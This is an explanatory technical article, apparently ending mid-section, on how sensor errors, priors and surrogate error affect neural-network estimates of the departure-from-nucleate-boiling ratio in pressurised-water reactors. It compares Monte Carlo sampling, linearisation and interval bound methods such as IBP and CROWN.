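# Carrying Sensor Uncertainty Through Neural Network Surrogates to Bound Safety Margins

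## What is a safety margin, and why estimate it with a neural network?

Engineers protect a hazardous machine by monitoring a few physical quantities, such as the pressure in a vessel or the temperature of a metal wall, and setting a value that each must not cross. The quantity is called a *safety quantity*, the value is its *safety limit*, and the distance between them is the *safety margin*. Often no instrument can measure the safety quantity directly, so operators have to calculate it from other measurements. The full physics calculation may take far too long to run while the machine operates, so some developers train a neural network to imitate it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a large set of worked examples. Once trained, it gives an answer almost at once. However, its inputs are inexact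 sensor readings, and it only approximates the physics calculation. The accuracy of the estimated margin depends on the size of both errors.

### Boiling on a fuel rod

Nuclear power offers a well-documented case. In a pressurised-water reactor, the fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called fuel rods, and water under high pressure flows past them and carries the heat away. Small bubbles form on the rods and break off into the stream, which improves cooling considerably. This process is called nucleate boiling. If the heat flux (the heat leaving each unit of rod surface per second) rises too high, the bubbles merge into a blanket of steam. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it, in its glossary entry *Departure from nucleate boiling (DNB)*, as the point where the insulating steam makes heat transfer fall rapidly. The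 rod must then run much hotter to shed the same heat, and its metal wall may soften or melt.

The safety quantity here is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

DNBR = (heat flux at which DNB would occur) / (actual heat flux)

The ratio equals 1 at DNB and is well above 1 when conditions are far from it. No sensor can measure the ratio, because its numerator, the critical heat flux, is a flux the rod has not reached. Engineers predict the critical heat flux with formulas fitted to laboratory tests. The formulas need the speed and steam content of the water right beside the rod, which nobody measures in a running core, so a computer code has to calculate them. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, is a draft that NRC staff wrote to pass on forty years of experience reviewing such formulas. It includes an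 example with a small test bundle of 25 rods. The code divides the water around the rods into 36 channels and each channel into 48 heights, which gives 1,728 values of DNBR, of which only the smallest matters for the safety margin.

Regulators require a DNBR limit above 1.0 because the formulas are imperfect. When a rod in a laboratory reaches DNB, the calculated DNBR should be exactly 1, but it scatters around 1 from test to test. A *probability distribution* describes such scatter by giving the probability that the value falls in any chosen range. Its *standard deviation* is the typical distance of a value from the average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). A *quantile* is the value that the quantity stays below with a given probability, so 95% of cases lie below the 95% quantile.

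The NRC's 1983 review of a formula from Exxon Nuclear (1983) provides an example of the arithmetic. Exxon had 714 data points from 14 series of tests. The calculated ratio at the onset of DNB averaged 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.098. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average, or about 1.15. Another sample of tests would have given a slightly different figure, so Exxon used a larger multiplier, about 1.86, to be 95% confident that the value was not too low. That gave 1.168, and Exxon proposed a limit of 1.17. Engineers write this requirement, a 95% quantile estimated with 95% confidence, as 95/95. The comparable limit for W-3, the formula Exxon had been using until then, was 1.30.

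So a limit partly reflects errors, and its value means little until the reader knows which errors it includes. An early version of the *Safety Limits (SLs)* for the U.S. EPR, a reactor design from AREVA NP, required a DNBR of at least 1.246 with one formula and 1.21 with another. Revision 7 required only that DNBR stay above 1.0, with 95% probability at 95% confidence. The later limit isn't necessarily less strict, because the probability requirement now covers the errors that the higher values used to include.

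### A slow code, a crude formula or a trained network

A plant has roughly three ways to get a DNBR value. One is a *reference code*, a three-dimensional simulation of water and heat in the core. Safety analysts run these codes in advance, on large computers, for hypothetical accidents. The codes are too slow for a protection system, which must decide within moments whether to shut down the reactor.

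Existing protection systems therefore use a simplified formula that the plant's own electronics can evaluate. The product sheet for the *Integrable High-Speed Data Processor* (2025) from Framatome, the French company that designs and services reactors, lists reduced precision, longer calculation time and lost margin among the results of this simplification. The plant loses margin because it has to stay further from the limit in case the crude formula is wrong, which usually means less power or less freedom to vary it.

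The remaining choice is a *surrogate*, a fast trained model that stands in for the reference code. Engineers do the slow work before the plant uses it, by running the code on many core conditions and training a network on the results. *Deep learning for safety assessment of nuclear power reactors* (Ayodeji, Amidu and colleagues, 2022) tabulates sixteen uses of neural networks in reactor safety work, and in fourteen of them the training data came from simulation. Networks trained this way can be at most as accurate as the code that produced their data. The review also warns that the opacity of these models will limit their use in practical reactor analysis until someone addresses it.

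### How the Framatome network works

The most detailed public description of an on-line DNBR network is the patent application *Method for Operating a Nuclear Reactor with Calculation of the CTFR* (2022). CTFR, "critical thermal flux ratio", is a literal translation of the French name for DNBR. The application dates from a French filing of 12 September 2018, and the European Patent Office (2024) granted the European version on 17 April 2024. Framatome owns a companion patent with the same filing date, *Procédé de protection d'un réacteur nucléaire et réacteur nucléaire correspondant* (Royere and Segond, 2021).

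Sensors measure the water pressure, the water temperature at the reactor vessel's inlet and outlet, the pump speed, the control rod positions, and the neutron flux outside the core, typically at six heights. A processor turns these measurements into the network's inputs. Pump speed gives the flow rate. Pressure, flow and the two temperatures give the thermal power. Neutron flux and thermal power together give the share of power at each height, and control rod position helps determine a factor for how much hotter the water gets in the worst channel than on average. The patent's main example has eleven inputs: pressure, flow, inlet temperature, thermal power, the hot-channel factor, and six numbers for the vertical power profile.

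Several of these inputs share a source. If the inlet thermometer reads slightly high, it changes the inlet temperature and can also change the thermal power. The thermal power in turn affects the hot-channel factor and all six numbers of the power profile, so one faulty reading can shift nine of the eleven inputs together.

The network passes the inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of fixed weights, adds fixed offsets, and bends the result with an S-shaped curve:

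Xᵢ = σ(Wᵢ Xᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here Xᵢ₋₁ is the input to layer i, Wᵢ its weights, bᵢ its offsets, and σ the curve. The last layer omits the curve and produces a single number, the lowest DNBR. The patent specifies at least two intermediate layers of at least five units each, and preferably ten or more of both, which is tiny by current standards. The calculation takes on the order of a millisecond because it is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, with no equations to solve iteratively.

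To train the network, engineers first draw at least 100,000 core states, and preferably a million, at random from the range of conditions that the relevant accidents could produce. A reference code, such as the FLICA code named in the patent, calculates the DNBR for each state. The engineers train the network on about 80% of the states and check it on the rest. They then connect it to accident simulations and test whether it behaves sensibly as conditions change.

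In operation, the processor compares the network's DNBR for each of the three or four cooling loops with thresholds that trigger an alarm or an emergency shutdown. The control rods drop if enough loops, for example a majority, reach the shutdown threshold. This voting helps when the sensors on one loop are faulty, but it doesn't protect against an error in the network, because every loop uses the same one.

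The thresholds already include a fixed allowance for measurement and calculation uncertainty, which engineers conventionally set beforehand. The network returns a single number per loop, with no estimate of its uncertainty, whatever the state of the core. But the same temperature error may barely change DNBR in one condition and change it a lot in another. The allowance has to be large enough for the sensitive conditions, so the plant gives up power unnecessarily in the others. The alternative is to calculate the uncertainty for each reading.

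### What Framatome reports

In its 2025 product sheet, Framatome claims that the processor is up to 1,000 times faster than the existing on-site system and up to 100 times more precise. The sheet is sales material and gives no table of errors. Precision here means agreement with values that a supercomputer calculated beforehand, so the factor of 100 describes how closely the network copies the reference code. Framatome also claims in a heading that real-time processing "eliminates DNBR uncertainties", but a better copy of the code cannot remove errors in the sensors or in the code itself.

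The company's engineers made a more restrained claim at a European conference in May 2025. *Leveraging AI for Enhanced Efficiency and Safety in Nuclear Plants* (Berland, Corrieri et al., 2025) reported higher accuracy in predicting DNBR in both steady and changing conditions, but its abstract gave no numbers. The poster shows the planned steps toward use in a plant, from reference simulations to a neural network to TXS Compact, Framatome's line of safety electronics.

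Eighteen months earlier, in *Quantification d'incertitude dans les réseaux de neurones pour des applications critiques*, Segond, Lefebvre and colleagues (2023) from Framatome and the French utility EDF thought that neural networks could rebuild safety functions inside protection systems and suit the hardware well. But they wrote that the nuclear regulator would first want to know how good the uncertainty estimates are, especially for real conditions unlike the training data. They also doubted whether every method of estimating uncertainty would fit the memory and computing power of plant electronics.

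In June 2026 the NRC approved the electronics, the basic TXS Compact platform, according to Framatome's *TXS Compact Platform Expansion Supplement To Topical Report* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting with the regulator. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the review covered manufacturing, source code and quality assurance. Framatome's announcement did not say that the approval extends to the DNBR network, or name any plant that uses such a network.

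### Three errors

Let x be the true state of the core and r the sensor reading. Write N for the network, C for the reference code and D for the DNBR that the rod really has. The total error of the displayed value splits exactly into three parts:

N(r) − D = [N(r) − N(x)] + [N(x) − C(x)] + [C(x) − D]

The first bracket is the effect of *sensor error*, which arises because the network received the sensor reading instead of the true state. The second is the *surrogate error*, the difference between the network and the code for the same input. The third is the error of the *reference code* relative to reality, including the error of the critical heat flux formula it uses.

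Sensor error, surrogate error and the code's own error need different evidence. Estimating sensor error requires knowledge of the instruments. Surrogate error is easy to study, because anyone with the code can run it again and compare the results. The code's own error is the hardest to study, since only experiments reveal it. Reactor engineers have long tracked such uncertainties separately. AREVA NP's *Incore Trip Setpoint and Transient Methodology for U.S. EPR* has separate entries in its contents list for the uncertainty of the temperature, pressure, flow and neutron measurements, of the critical heat flux formula, and of the on-line algorithm. If a network replaced that algorithm, its error would belong under the same entry.

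A traditional DNBR limit such as 1.17 or 1.30 accounts only for the code's error. Kaizer and colleagues state that it depends only on the performance of the heat flux formula, not on conditions at the plant. They add that anyone who moves the formula to a different thermal-hydraulic code has to validate the combination again from the start, because the formula's performance was measured with inputs from the old code. A network is, in effect, a different code, so anyone who wants to keep the old limit has to show how much the network's results differ from the original code's and allow for that difference.

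### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the network displays a DNBR of 1.40 and the safety limit is 1.30, so the displayed margin is 0.10. Both numbers are invented, though 1.30 matches the old W-3 limit and, like that limit, is assumed to include the reference code's own error. May the reactor keep running at this power?

The DNBR that the reference code would give for the true state, C(x), has to exceed 1.30, but nobody knows its value. When the display shows 1.40, the true state may be a little worse than the reading. The network might give 1.37 for the true state and the code 1.35, which is above the limit. Or the network might give 1.33 and the code 1.28, which is below it.

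If the possible values of C(x) followed a bell curve centred on 1.40, the answer would turn on a single number. DNBR would be above 1.30 with at least 95% probability provided the standard deviation was no more than 0.10 / 1.645, or about 0.061. Real cases are less convenient. The curve may be lopsided, its centre may not be 1.40, and somebody has to find out how wide it is. Getting to an answer takes these steps:

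1. Describe how the sensors err, and turn the reading into a probability distribution over the true states that could lie behind it.
2. Pass that distribution through the network to get the spread of DNBR values.
3. Decide what to state about the spread, such as a value that DNBR exceeds with 95% probability, or an average like the expected number of rods in DNB.
4. Check that the stated probability is correct, which an accurate network does not guarantee.
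5. Subtract an allowance for the surrogate error.
6. Compare the result with 1.30, and weigh the power lost through caution against the risk it removes.
7. Work out in which conditions the result holds, and how operators would notice that the plant had left them.

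## What does a sensor reading say about the true state?

Every reading is the true value plus an error:

r = x + e

Here r is the reading, x is the true value and e is the error. In *The Nature and Role of True Value in Monte Carlo Uncertainty Analyses*, a paper on Canadian reactors, Sermer and Weaver treat this equation as the definition of error. They reject the rearranged version, in which the true value is the reading plus an error, because the true value exists independently of the sensor.

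Engineers test a pressure gauge by applying a known pressure many times and recording what it shows. This gives them an *error model*, the probability of each reading for a given true state. An operator has the reverse problem of inferring an unknown state from one reading, and the error model alone isn't enough to do that.

### What an error consists of

*Noise* changes from one reading to the next. If the noise in successive readings is independent, averaging n readings reduces it by a factor of √n, so averaging 100 cuts it tenfold. But readings taken close together often aren't independent. NIST (2019), the U.S. standards institute, warns that repeat measurements made on a single day may understate the real variability.

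*Bias* stays the same from reading to reading, and much of it comes from calibration. A technician adjusts the instrument to match a reference input, but the reference has its own error. That error affects every later reading, so averaging over time doesn't reduce it. UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, calls the uncertainty from the reference an imported uncertainty.

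*Drift* is a bias that changes slowly after calibration. UKAS suggests that a reliable history may let the user predict it. In *Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors*, Russomanno, Basu and Rennick collected calibration sheets going back to the start of the Bruce A and B nuclear stations in Ontario. One transmitter should have produced 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top. After 2,080 days technicians found it at 4.18 and 20.15, roughly 1% of its span too high. They reset it, and 803 days later it had drifted the other way, to 3.86 and 19.90. Plots of drift against time since calibration showed no trend that would allow prediction, so the engineers treated drift as random and estimated its spread from the records.

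The plots also showed that the drift was skewed, but the engineers used a normal distribution anyway because they had plenty of data. This is a weak reason, since more data makes a skew easier to see but doesn't remove it. The long tail may lie on the dangerous side of the limit.

*Response lag* causes error only when conditions change, so records of steady operation don't reveal it. Suppose a thermometer has a time constant of 4 seconds, meaning that it registers about 63% of a sudden temperature change in that time. If the water warms steadily by 0.5 °C per second, the reading trails the true temperature by 4 × 0.5 = 2 °C. Averaging the last ten seconds of readings adds another five seconds of delay, and so another 2.5 °C of error.

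An accident can also change the errors themselves, for instance by exposing an instrument to steam. The Bruce calculation has a term for this, but the engineers left its value to be set in the analysis of each accident.

### Adding the pieces up

Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. Known biases don't cancel this way, so engineers add them directly with their signs. One trip circuit at Bruce had a transmitter with a random error of 1.721% of span and a second instrument with 0.326%. Together they give about 1.75%, only slightly more than the transmitter's error alone. The biases, −0.020% and +0.032%, add up to +0.012%, which shifts the limits to +1.76% and −1.74%.

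The manufacturers' figures for the same circuit gave only 1.10%. Russomanno and colleagues thought much of the difference could come from the plant's test equipment, which was less accurate than industry practice requires. Anyone who builds an error model from data sheets alone would miss this kind of error.

Data sheets often give a limit such as ±1% without stating how often the instrument stays within it. The Bruce engineers assumed that such a limit meant two standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation 0.5%. When only the limits are known, the rule in JCGM 101 (2008), an international guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, is to assign equal probability to every value between them. For ±1%, that gives a slightly more cautious standard deviation of 0.58%.

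### Errors that several sensors share

Plants install several sensors for the same quantity, and averaging them helps only with errors that differ between them. Suppose that m sensors each take n readings. Let w be the standard deviation of the noise, b that of each sensor's own bias and drift, and c that of an error common to all the sensors, such as one from a shared reference gauge. The average then has the variance (squared standard deviation)

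c² + b²/m + w²/(mn)

For a power measurement with w = 0.5%, b = 0.7% and c = 0.5%, a single reading has a standard error of about 1%. Averaging 100 readings from one sensor reduces that to 0.86%, and averaging 100 readings from each of four sensors reduces it to 0.61%. Adding more sensors or readings cannot reduce it below c, the 0.5% error that all the sensors share.

| Error | Average over time | Average over redundant sensors |
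|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shrinks, if readings are independent | Shrinks |
| One sensor's bias or drift | Stays | Shrinks |
| Response lag | Grows | Stays, if the sensors are alike |
| Error common to all sensors | Stays | Stays |

Sensor errors can also be partly shared. Quach, Sermer and colleagues (2011), in *A Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Type Analysis*, studied the 480 fuel channels of the Bruce reactors, where water flows through separate inner and outer zones. They modelled variation in the power at which a dry patch forms on the fuel, but the same structure suits sensor errors. Each channel's deviation is the sum of a part common to the whole core, a part common to its zone and a part of its own. The *covariance* of two channels, which measures how far they vary together, equals the variance of the parts they share. These are the core-wide and zone parts if the channels are in the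 same zone, and only the core-wide part if they are not. Simulations with this model closely reproduced the correlations in the data.

Redundant sensors can also help to detect drift. *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* (Hashemian, 2021) describes a procedure in which a computer averages the sensors that measure the same quantity and flags any that deviates from the average by more than a preset limit. Technicians then check the flagged sensors physically. The NRC approved a method of this type in August 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). But subtracting the average removes any shared error along with the true value. If four gauges all drift upward by 1%, every deviation stays at zero. A technician would have to compare at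 least one of them with an outside standard to find the drift.

### One sensor behind several inputs

In Framatome's network, an error in the inlet thermometer can shift nine of the eleven inputs. Thermal power, for example, is roughly proportional to the flow times the temperature rise between inlet and outlet. If the rise is 35 °C and the inlet thermometer reads 0.5 °C high, the processor calculates a rise 0.5 °C too small and a power about 1.4% too low. The high inlet temperature lowers the network's predicted DNBR, while the low power raises it. An analyst who drew the two errors independently would miss this partial cancellation and overstate the spread. For other pairs of inputs, the effects reinforce each other, and independent draws would understate the spread.

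JCGM 101 recommends, where possible, rewriting dependent inputs in terms of the independent quantities behind them. For the reactor, that means drawing one error for each physical sensor and using the plant's own formulas to compute all eleven inputs from each draw. This automatically accounts for the dependence between the inputs.

Sometimes the analyst knows only the standard errors of the inputs and the correlations between them. The guide then uses a joint normal distribution. For two inputs with readings r₁ and r₂, standard errors u₁ and u₂ and correlation ρ, a draw takes two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and sets

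x₁ = r₁ + u₁z₁

x₂ = r₂ + u₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

Because z₁ appears in both lines, the two inputs have the intended correlation. The only joint distribution the guide explicitly covers is the joint normal, so an analyst with skewed, correlated errors needs another way to sample them.

### From the reading to the true state

In the general method of JCGM 101, the analyst draws many sets of inputs from their distributions, calculates the output for each set and sorts the outputs. The sorted list gives the average, spread and any quantile. But the method needs a distribution for the true inputs, and a sensor supplies only a reading. When the only information is an estimate and its standard error, the guide assigns a normal distribution centred on the estimate. For a sensor, this means drawing samples around the reading.

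That is a choice, and it has an alternative. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, uses Bayes' rule:

p(x | r) = K · p(x) · p(r | x)

The term p(r | x) is the error model, and p(x) is the *prior*, the probability of each true value before the reading arrived. The constant K makes the probabilities add up to 1. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each true value given the reading. Samples drawn around the reading match the posterior only if the errors are symmetric and the prior is flat, meaning that every true value was equally plausible beforehand.

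When the prior and the error model are both normal, the posterior is normal too. Its centre is a weighted average of the prior's centre y₀ and the reading, and each weight is one over the squared standard error:

centre = (w₀y₀ + wₘr) / (w₀ + wₘ), standard deviation = 1/√(w₀ + wₘ), with w₀ = 1/u₀² and wₘ = 1/uₘ²

Suppose a reactor's power reads 102% with a standard error of 1%. With a flat prior, the estimate of the true power is 102 ± 1%. If the plant normally sits at 100 ± 0.5%, its history is more precise than the reading, so the history gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4, against 1/1² = 1 for the reading. The estimate becomes (4 × 100 + 102)/5 = 100.4%, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45%.

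A reading can also outweigh the prior. In *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, Puydarrieux, Pou and colleagues (2019) combine a prior of 50 ± 9 with a reading of 57 ± 5 and get 55.3 ± 4.4, which is closer to the reading. They argue that the uncertainty shouldn't automatically be centred on the measured value. They admit that finding the prior is hard, and list possible sources such as production records, computer codes and past calibrations.

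The choice of prior matters a great deal in the DNBR example. Suppose the display shows a DNBR of 1.40 when power reads 102%, DNBR falls by 0.03 for each extra 1% of power, and power is the only uncertain input. With 95% probability, DNBR exceeds about 1.35 under the flat prior and about 1.43 under the prior based on the plant's history. The difference of nearly 0.08 is most of the displayed margin of 0.10, and it comes entirely from a belief about how the plant usually behaves.

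### Which prior is cautious?

In this case the flat prior is more cautious, because the reading is above normal and high power is dangerous. Below a reading of about 98.9%, the prior based on the plant's history is more cautious. A reading of 98% gives an upper 95% bound on power of 99.6% with the flat prior and 100.3% with the plant's history, because given that history the sensor is probably reading low.

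It is better to compare how often each bound holds for a given true power. The flat-prior bound is the reading plus 1.645%, and it exceeds the true power in 95% of readings, whatever the true power is. The bound based on history exceeds the true power almost always when that power is 100%, but in only 37% of readings when it is 101%, and almost never when it is 104%. The history-based bound holds 95% of the time on average over normal operation, but it fails mostly when power is unusually high.

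Protection systems exist for those states. If power rises to 104% and the sensor reads 104%, combining the reading with the normal-operation prior gives an estimate of 100.8 ± 0.45%. JCGM 106 deals mainly with inspecting items such as ball bearings, and uses the posterior partly to choose guard bands, the gaps between a limit and the readings an inspector will accept. Its recipes for building a prior from past items assume a stable production process, but a reactor in an accident is no longer running the process that generated its history.

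One remedy is a prior with two parts. For example, it could give a 99% probability that the plant is running normally, with power at 100 ± 0.5%, and a 1% probability of a disturbance, with power at 100 ± 10%. The probability of a disturbance is then only about 0.5% after a reading of 102%, but 38% after 104% and above 99.9% after 106%. The posterior therefore shifts gradually towards the sensor as the reading becomes less consistent with normal operation. However, the 38% figure depends heavily on the assumed 1% probability of a disturbance, which nobody knows well. For a safety bound, the flat prior is easier to defend, though it gives up some margin in ordinary operation.

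Sermer and Weaver reach a similar bound without a prior. They imagine a "fictitious reactor" whose true state equals the reading, add random sensor errors to that state, and record how much the calculated result changes. They assume that errors have nearly the same effect in the real reactor, and correct the calculated result accordingly. This works if the effect of an error changes slowly with the state. It is less safe near a sharp change in behaviour, because the reading and the true state may lie on opposite sides of it.

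The correction also shifts samples in the right direction. If a sensor is known to read 0.3% high on average, the true state is likely to be 0.3% below the reading, so samples should be centred there. Adding simulated errors to the reading would centre them 0.3% above it.

### Counting the same error twice

Past readings already include sensor error. If true power varies by ±0.5% and the sensor adds ±1%, the readings vary by √(0.5² + 1²), about ±1.12%. An analyst who used 1.12% as the width of the prior would estimate true power at 101.1 ± 0.75% for a reading of 102%, instead of 100.4 ± 0.45%.

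The effect is larger when the safety quantity is a maximum. If ten fuel channels each have a true power of exactly 100 and a measurement error of ±1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 101.5, because some channel will usually have a large positive error. If an analyst then adds fresh random errors to the estimates, the highest will average about 102.2, although no channel's true power is above 100.

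Sermer and Weaver found this problem in a standard method of Canadian safety analysis. They estimated the maximum channel power from almost 2,000 reactor states recorded over three years at the Darlington station. The standard method, which added error draws to estimates that already contained error, suggested that the power had exceeded its licence limit of 7,200 kW for a significant part of the time. Their own method, which calculated the error separately, did not. They called the standard result "unnecessarily pessimistic" in this case, although both results are estimates and nobody knows the true powers.

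A neural network can contain the sensor error less visibly, through its training data. In Framatome's patent, the training inputs are simulated states without sensor error, so the network approximates C(x), the code's answer for a true state, and the analyst has to add sensor errors by sampling. A developer could instead train a network on noisy readings, paired with the DNBR of the true states behind them. That network would learn a different function, the average DNBR for each reading.

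A one-variable example shows the difference. Suppose that DNBR is a straight line in true power, a + bx, and that power in the training data has a standard deviation of u₀. The readings add an independent error with a standard deviation of uₘ. A least-squares fit of DNBR to the readings has the slope

Cov(r, a + bx) / Var(r) = b · u₀² / (u₀² + uₘ²)

The error e adds to the variance of r but not to its covariance with DNBR, so the fitted slope is too shallow. With u₀ = 0.5 and uₘ = 1, it is 0.2b. For a reading of 102%, the fit gives the DNBR for a power of 100 + 0.2 × 2 = 100.4%. That power is the centre of the Bayesian posterior, because training on noisy readings has built the plant's history into the network as a prior.

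The uncertainty changes too. The true DNBR scatters around this fit with a standard deviation of 0.45|b|, which the analyst can measure by testing the fit on noisy readings. If the analyst instead samples readings around 102 ± 1 and passes them through the fit, the outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.2|b|, less than half the correct value. Adding this spread to the test error would count the sensor noise twice.

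The double counting is easier to see with a wide training range. If power in the training data varies by ±10%, the slope is 0.99b and the prior has almost no effect. The test error and the sampled spread are then both close to |b|, and either one alone gives about the right width. An analyst who combines them as if they were separate errors gets about 1.4|b|, which is 40% too wide.

Real networks have many inputs, and training on noisy data weakens the response to some more than to others. Where two inputs are correlated, the network may rely more on the cleaner one. The easiest test is to feed the network true states from the reference code and compare its response with the code's. If the network's DNBR changes less than the code's when power rises, the network has probably learned to compensate for some sensor error. Its predictions would then be slow to reflect an accident, and engineers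 would have to retrain it whenever they installed a sensor with a different error.

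## How is input uncertainty carried through the network?

The sensor error model gives a probability distribution over possible true states. Passing those states through the network produces a distribution of DNBR values, called the *output distribution*, and the 95% bound is one point on it. The output distribution rarely has a simple formula because every layer of the network is nonlinear, so analysts either approximate it or enclose it between limits.

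The invented reactor, with a displayed DNBR of 1.40 and a limit of 1.30, now gets four uncertain sensors. Assume that their errors are independent and normal, that the prior is flat, and that DNBR responds to small changes like this:

| Quantity | Standard error | Change in DNBR per unit | Change in DNBR per standard error | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1% | −0.025 per 1% | −0.025 | 31% |
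| Inlet temperature | 1 °C | −0.02 per °C | −0.020 | 20% |
| Pressure | 1 bar | +0.01 per bar | +0.010 | 5% |
| Flow | 1.5% | +0.02 per 1% | +0.030 | 44% |

The earlier example, in which only power was uncertain, used a slightly steeper slope of 0.03 per 1% of power. Both slopes are invented.

### Drawing samples

The most direct method is *Monte Carlo* sampling, the draw-and-sort procedure of JCGM 101. For the reactor, its steps are:

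1. Draw one error for each physical sensor, subtract it from the reading, and compute all the network's inputs from the result.
2. Discard the state if it is physically impossible, such as one with negative flow, and draw again.
3. Run the network on the state and store the DNBR.
4. Repeat until there are n results, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
6. Read off the statistic. The 500th lowest of 10,000 values estimates the 95% bound, and the share of values below 1.30 estimates the exceedance probability.

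In the example, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.045. The 500th lowest of the 10,000 values is about 1.326, and about 130 values (1.3%) are below 1.30. So the reactor passes at the 95% level by about 0.026, before accounting for the network's own error.

Another run with fresh random numbers would give slightly different results. The standard error of an estimated probability p is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

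For p = 1.3% and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points. The formula for a quantile's standard error is similar but also divides by the output's probability density at that quantile. Here it gives about 0.001 for the 95% bound, which is small compared with the margin. With 100 draws it would be about 0.01. An analyst who wants a stated confidence that the bound is not too high can pick a slightly lower value from the sorted list of outputs, which is how tolerance limits work.

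The number of inputs doesn't appear in these formulas, so sampling eleven inputs takes no more draws than sampling one. This is a large part of sampling's appeal. But the error shrinks only with the square root of n, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws. Rare events also require many draws. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million.

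Discarding draws too freely can overstate the safety margin. If analysts discard 2% of the draws and those happen to have the lowest DNBR, the 95% bound rises from 1.326 to 1.333 and the exceedance probability falls from 1.3% to zero. Analysts should discard only physically impossible states, and a rejection rate above a small fraction of a percent suggests that the error model is wrong. They should keep and flag any possible state that lies outside the network's training data, because deleting it would hide the fact that the network is extrapolating.

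Sampling error is also usually a small part of the total error. In the earlier example, the choice between a flat prior and one based on the plant's history moved the bound by nearly 0.08, roughly eighty times the standard error from 10,000 draws. Running a million draws would reduce the sampling error but leave the much larger effect of the prior unchanged.

### Replacing the network with a straight line

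Over a small enough range, a smooth network is nearly a straight line. *Linearisation* uses this. It takes the network's slope with respect to each input at the reading, and treats those slopes as constant over the range of the sensor errors. If g is the list of slopes (the *gradient*) and Σ is the table of the input errors' variances and covariances, then

output variance ≈ gᵀ Σ g = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

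When the errors are independent, only the terms with i = j remain, and the variance is the sum of the squared effects in the table above:

0.025² + 0.020² + 0.010² + 0.030² = 0.002025

The square root is 0.045. If the output is normal, the 95% bound is 1.40 − 1.645 × 0.045 = 1.326.

A computer calculates the gradient from the network's weights using the chain rule. For a network like Framatome's, it multiplies the weight matrices together, scaling between each pair by the slope of each unit's S-shaped activation curve. This takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice, so linearisation suits slow plant electronics.

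The formula also shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, flow measurement error causes 44% of the variance. Halving the flow meter's error would raise the bound from 1.326 to 1.340, while halving the pressure gauge's error would raise it by only about 0.001. The effect of correlation is also easy to see from the formula. If the errors in power and inlet temperature had a correlation of −0.5, they would partly cancel, and the bound would be 1.336. With a correlation of +0.5, it would be 1.317.

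The weakness is curvature. Let H be the table of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as the inputs change. For normal errors, the second-order terms that linearisation leaves out are

shift in the mean = ½ tr(HΣ)

added variance = ½ tr(HΣHΣ)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose that DNBR falls faster as power rises, with the slope steepening by 0.005 for each extra 1% of power. The mean then shifts down by 0.0025, and the variance barely changes. The distribution also becomes lopsided, with a longer tail on the dangerous side. Together these effects lower the 95% bound from 1.326 to about 1.322, which an engineer could cover with a small allowance.

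A sharp bend is worse, and one can arise when the place with the lowest DNBR along the fuel changes. Suppose that power is the only uncertain input. At the reading, the worst place has a DNBR of 1.40 and loses 0.01 for each standard error of extra power, while another place has 1.41 and loses 0.05. Linearisation at the reading uses only the slope of 0.01 and gives a 95% bound of 1.384. But the other place becomes the worst once power is a quarter of a standard error above the reading, so the correct bound is 1.328. The second-order terms don't help, because the curvature at the reading is zero. A network with smooth curves would round off this corner, but if it copies the code well, its slope will still change quickly nearby.

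Sampling catches this because it runs the network on states beyond the corner. The *unscented transform* takes less computation. It runs the network on a few chosen states (commonly nine for four inputs) and estimates the mean and variance from the results. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) groups it with Monte Carlo as a method that can handle larger networks but offers no formal guarantee. To get a quantile from the estimated mean and variance, the analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution.

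### Putting a box around the inputs

Some analysts use *interval propagation*, which carries limits rather than probabilities through the network. They give each input a lower and an upper limit and look for the lowest DNBR that any combination within those limits can produce. The allowed combinations form a box with one dimension per input. This method makes sense when a data sheet gives only a limit such as ±1%, or when nobody knows how the errors are correlated.

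Searching the box with an optimisation program takes many runs of the network. The search may also stop at a local low point and miss the true minimum, in which case the reported worst case is not the worst. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) avoids the search. It pushes the whole box through the network layer by layer, storing each number as a centre μ and a radius ρ:

μ′ = Wμ + b, ρ′ = |W|ρ

|W| is the weight table with all minus signs removed. Because the S-shaped curve always rises, applying it to μ′ − ρ′ and μ′ + ρ′ gives the limits for the next layer. The calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and the final interval always contains every output that the box can produce.

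However, the interval is often much too wide. Suppose two units in a layer both equal the input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. IBP stores only the limits of each unit, not the fact that the two are always equal, so it gives the interval from −2 to 2. This extra width can build up with every layer.

*CROWN* keeps that link. It replaces each unit's curve with two straight lines, one never below the curve and one never above it. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line runs from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. This line is exact at both ends and 0.75 too high where the input is 0. CROWN then combines the lines for all the units to write bounds on the output in terms of the original inputs, so matching terms cancel. In the subtraction example,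 it gives exactly 0.

### The price of the worst corner

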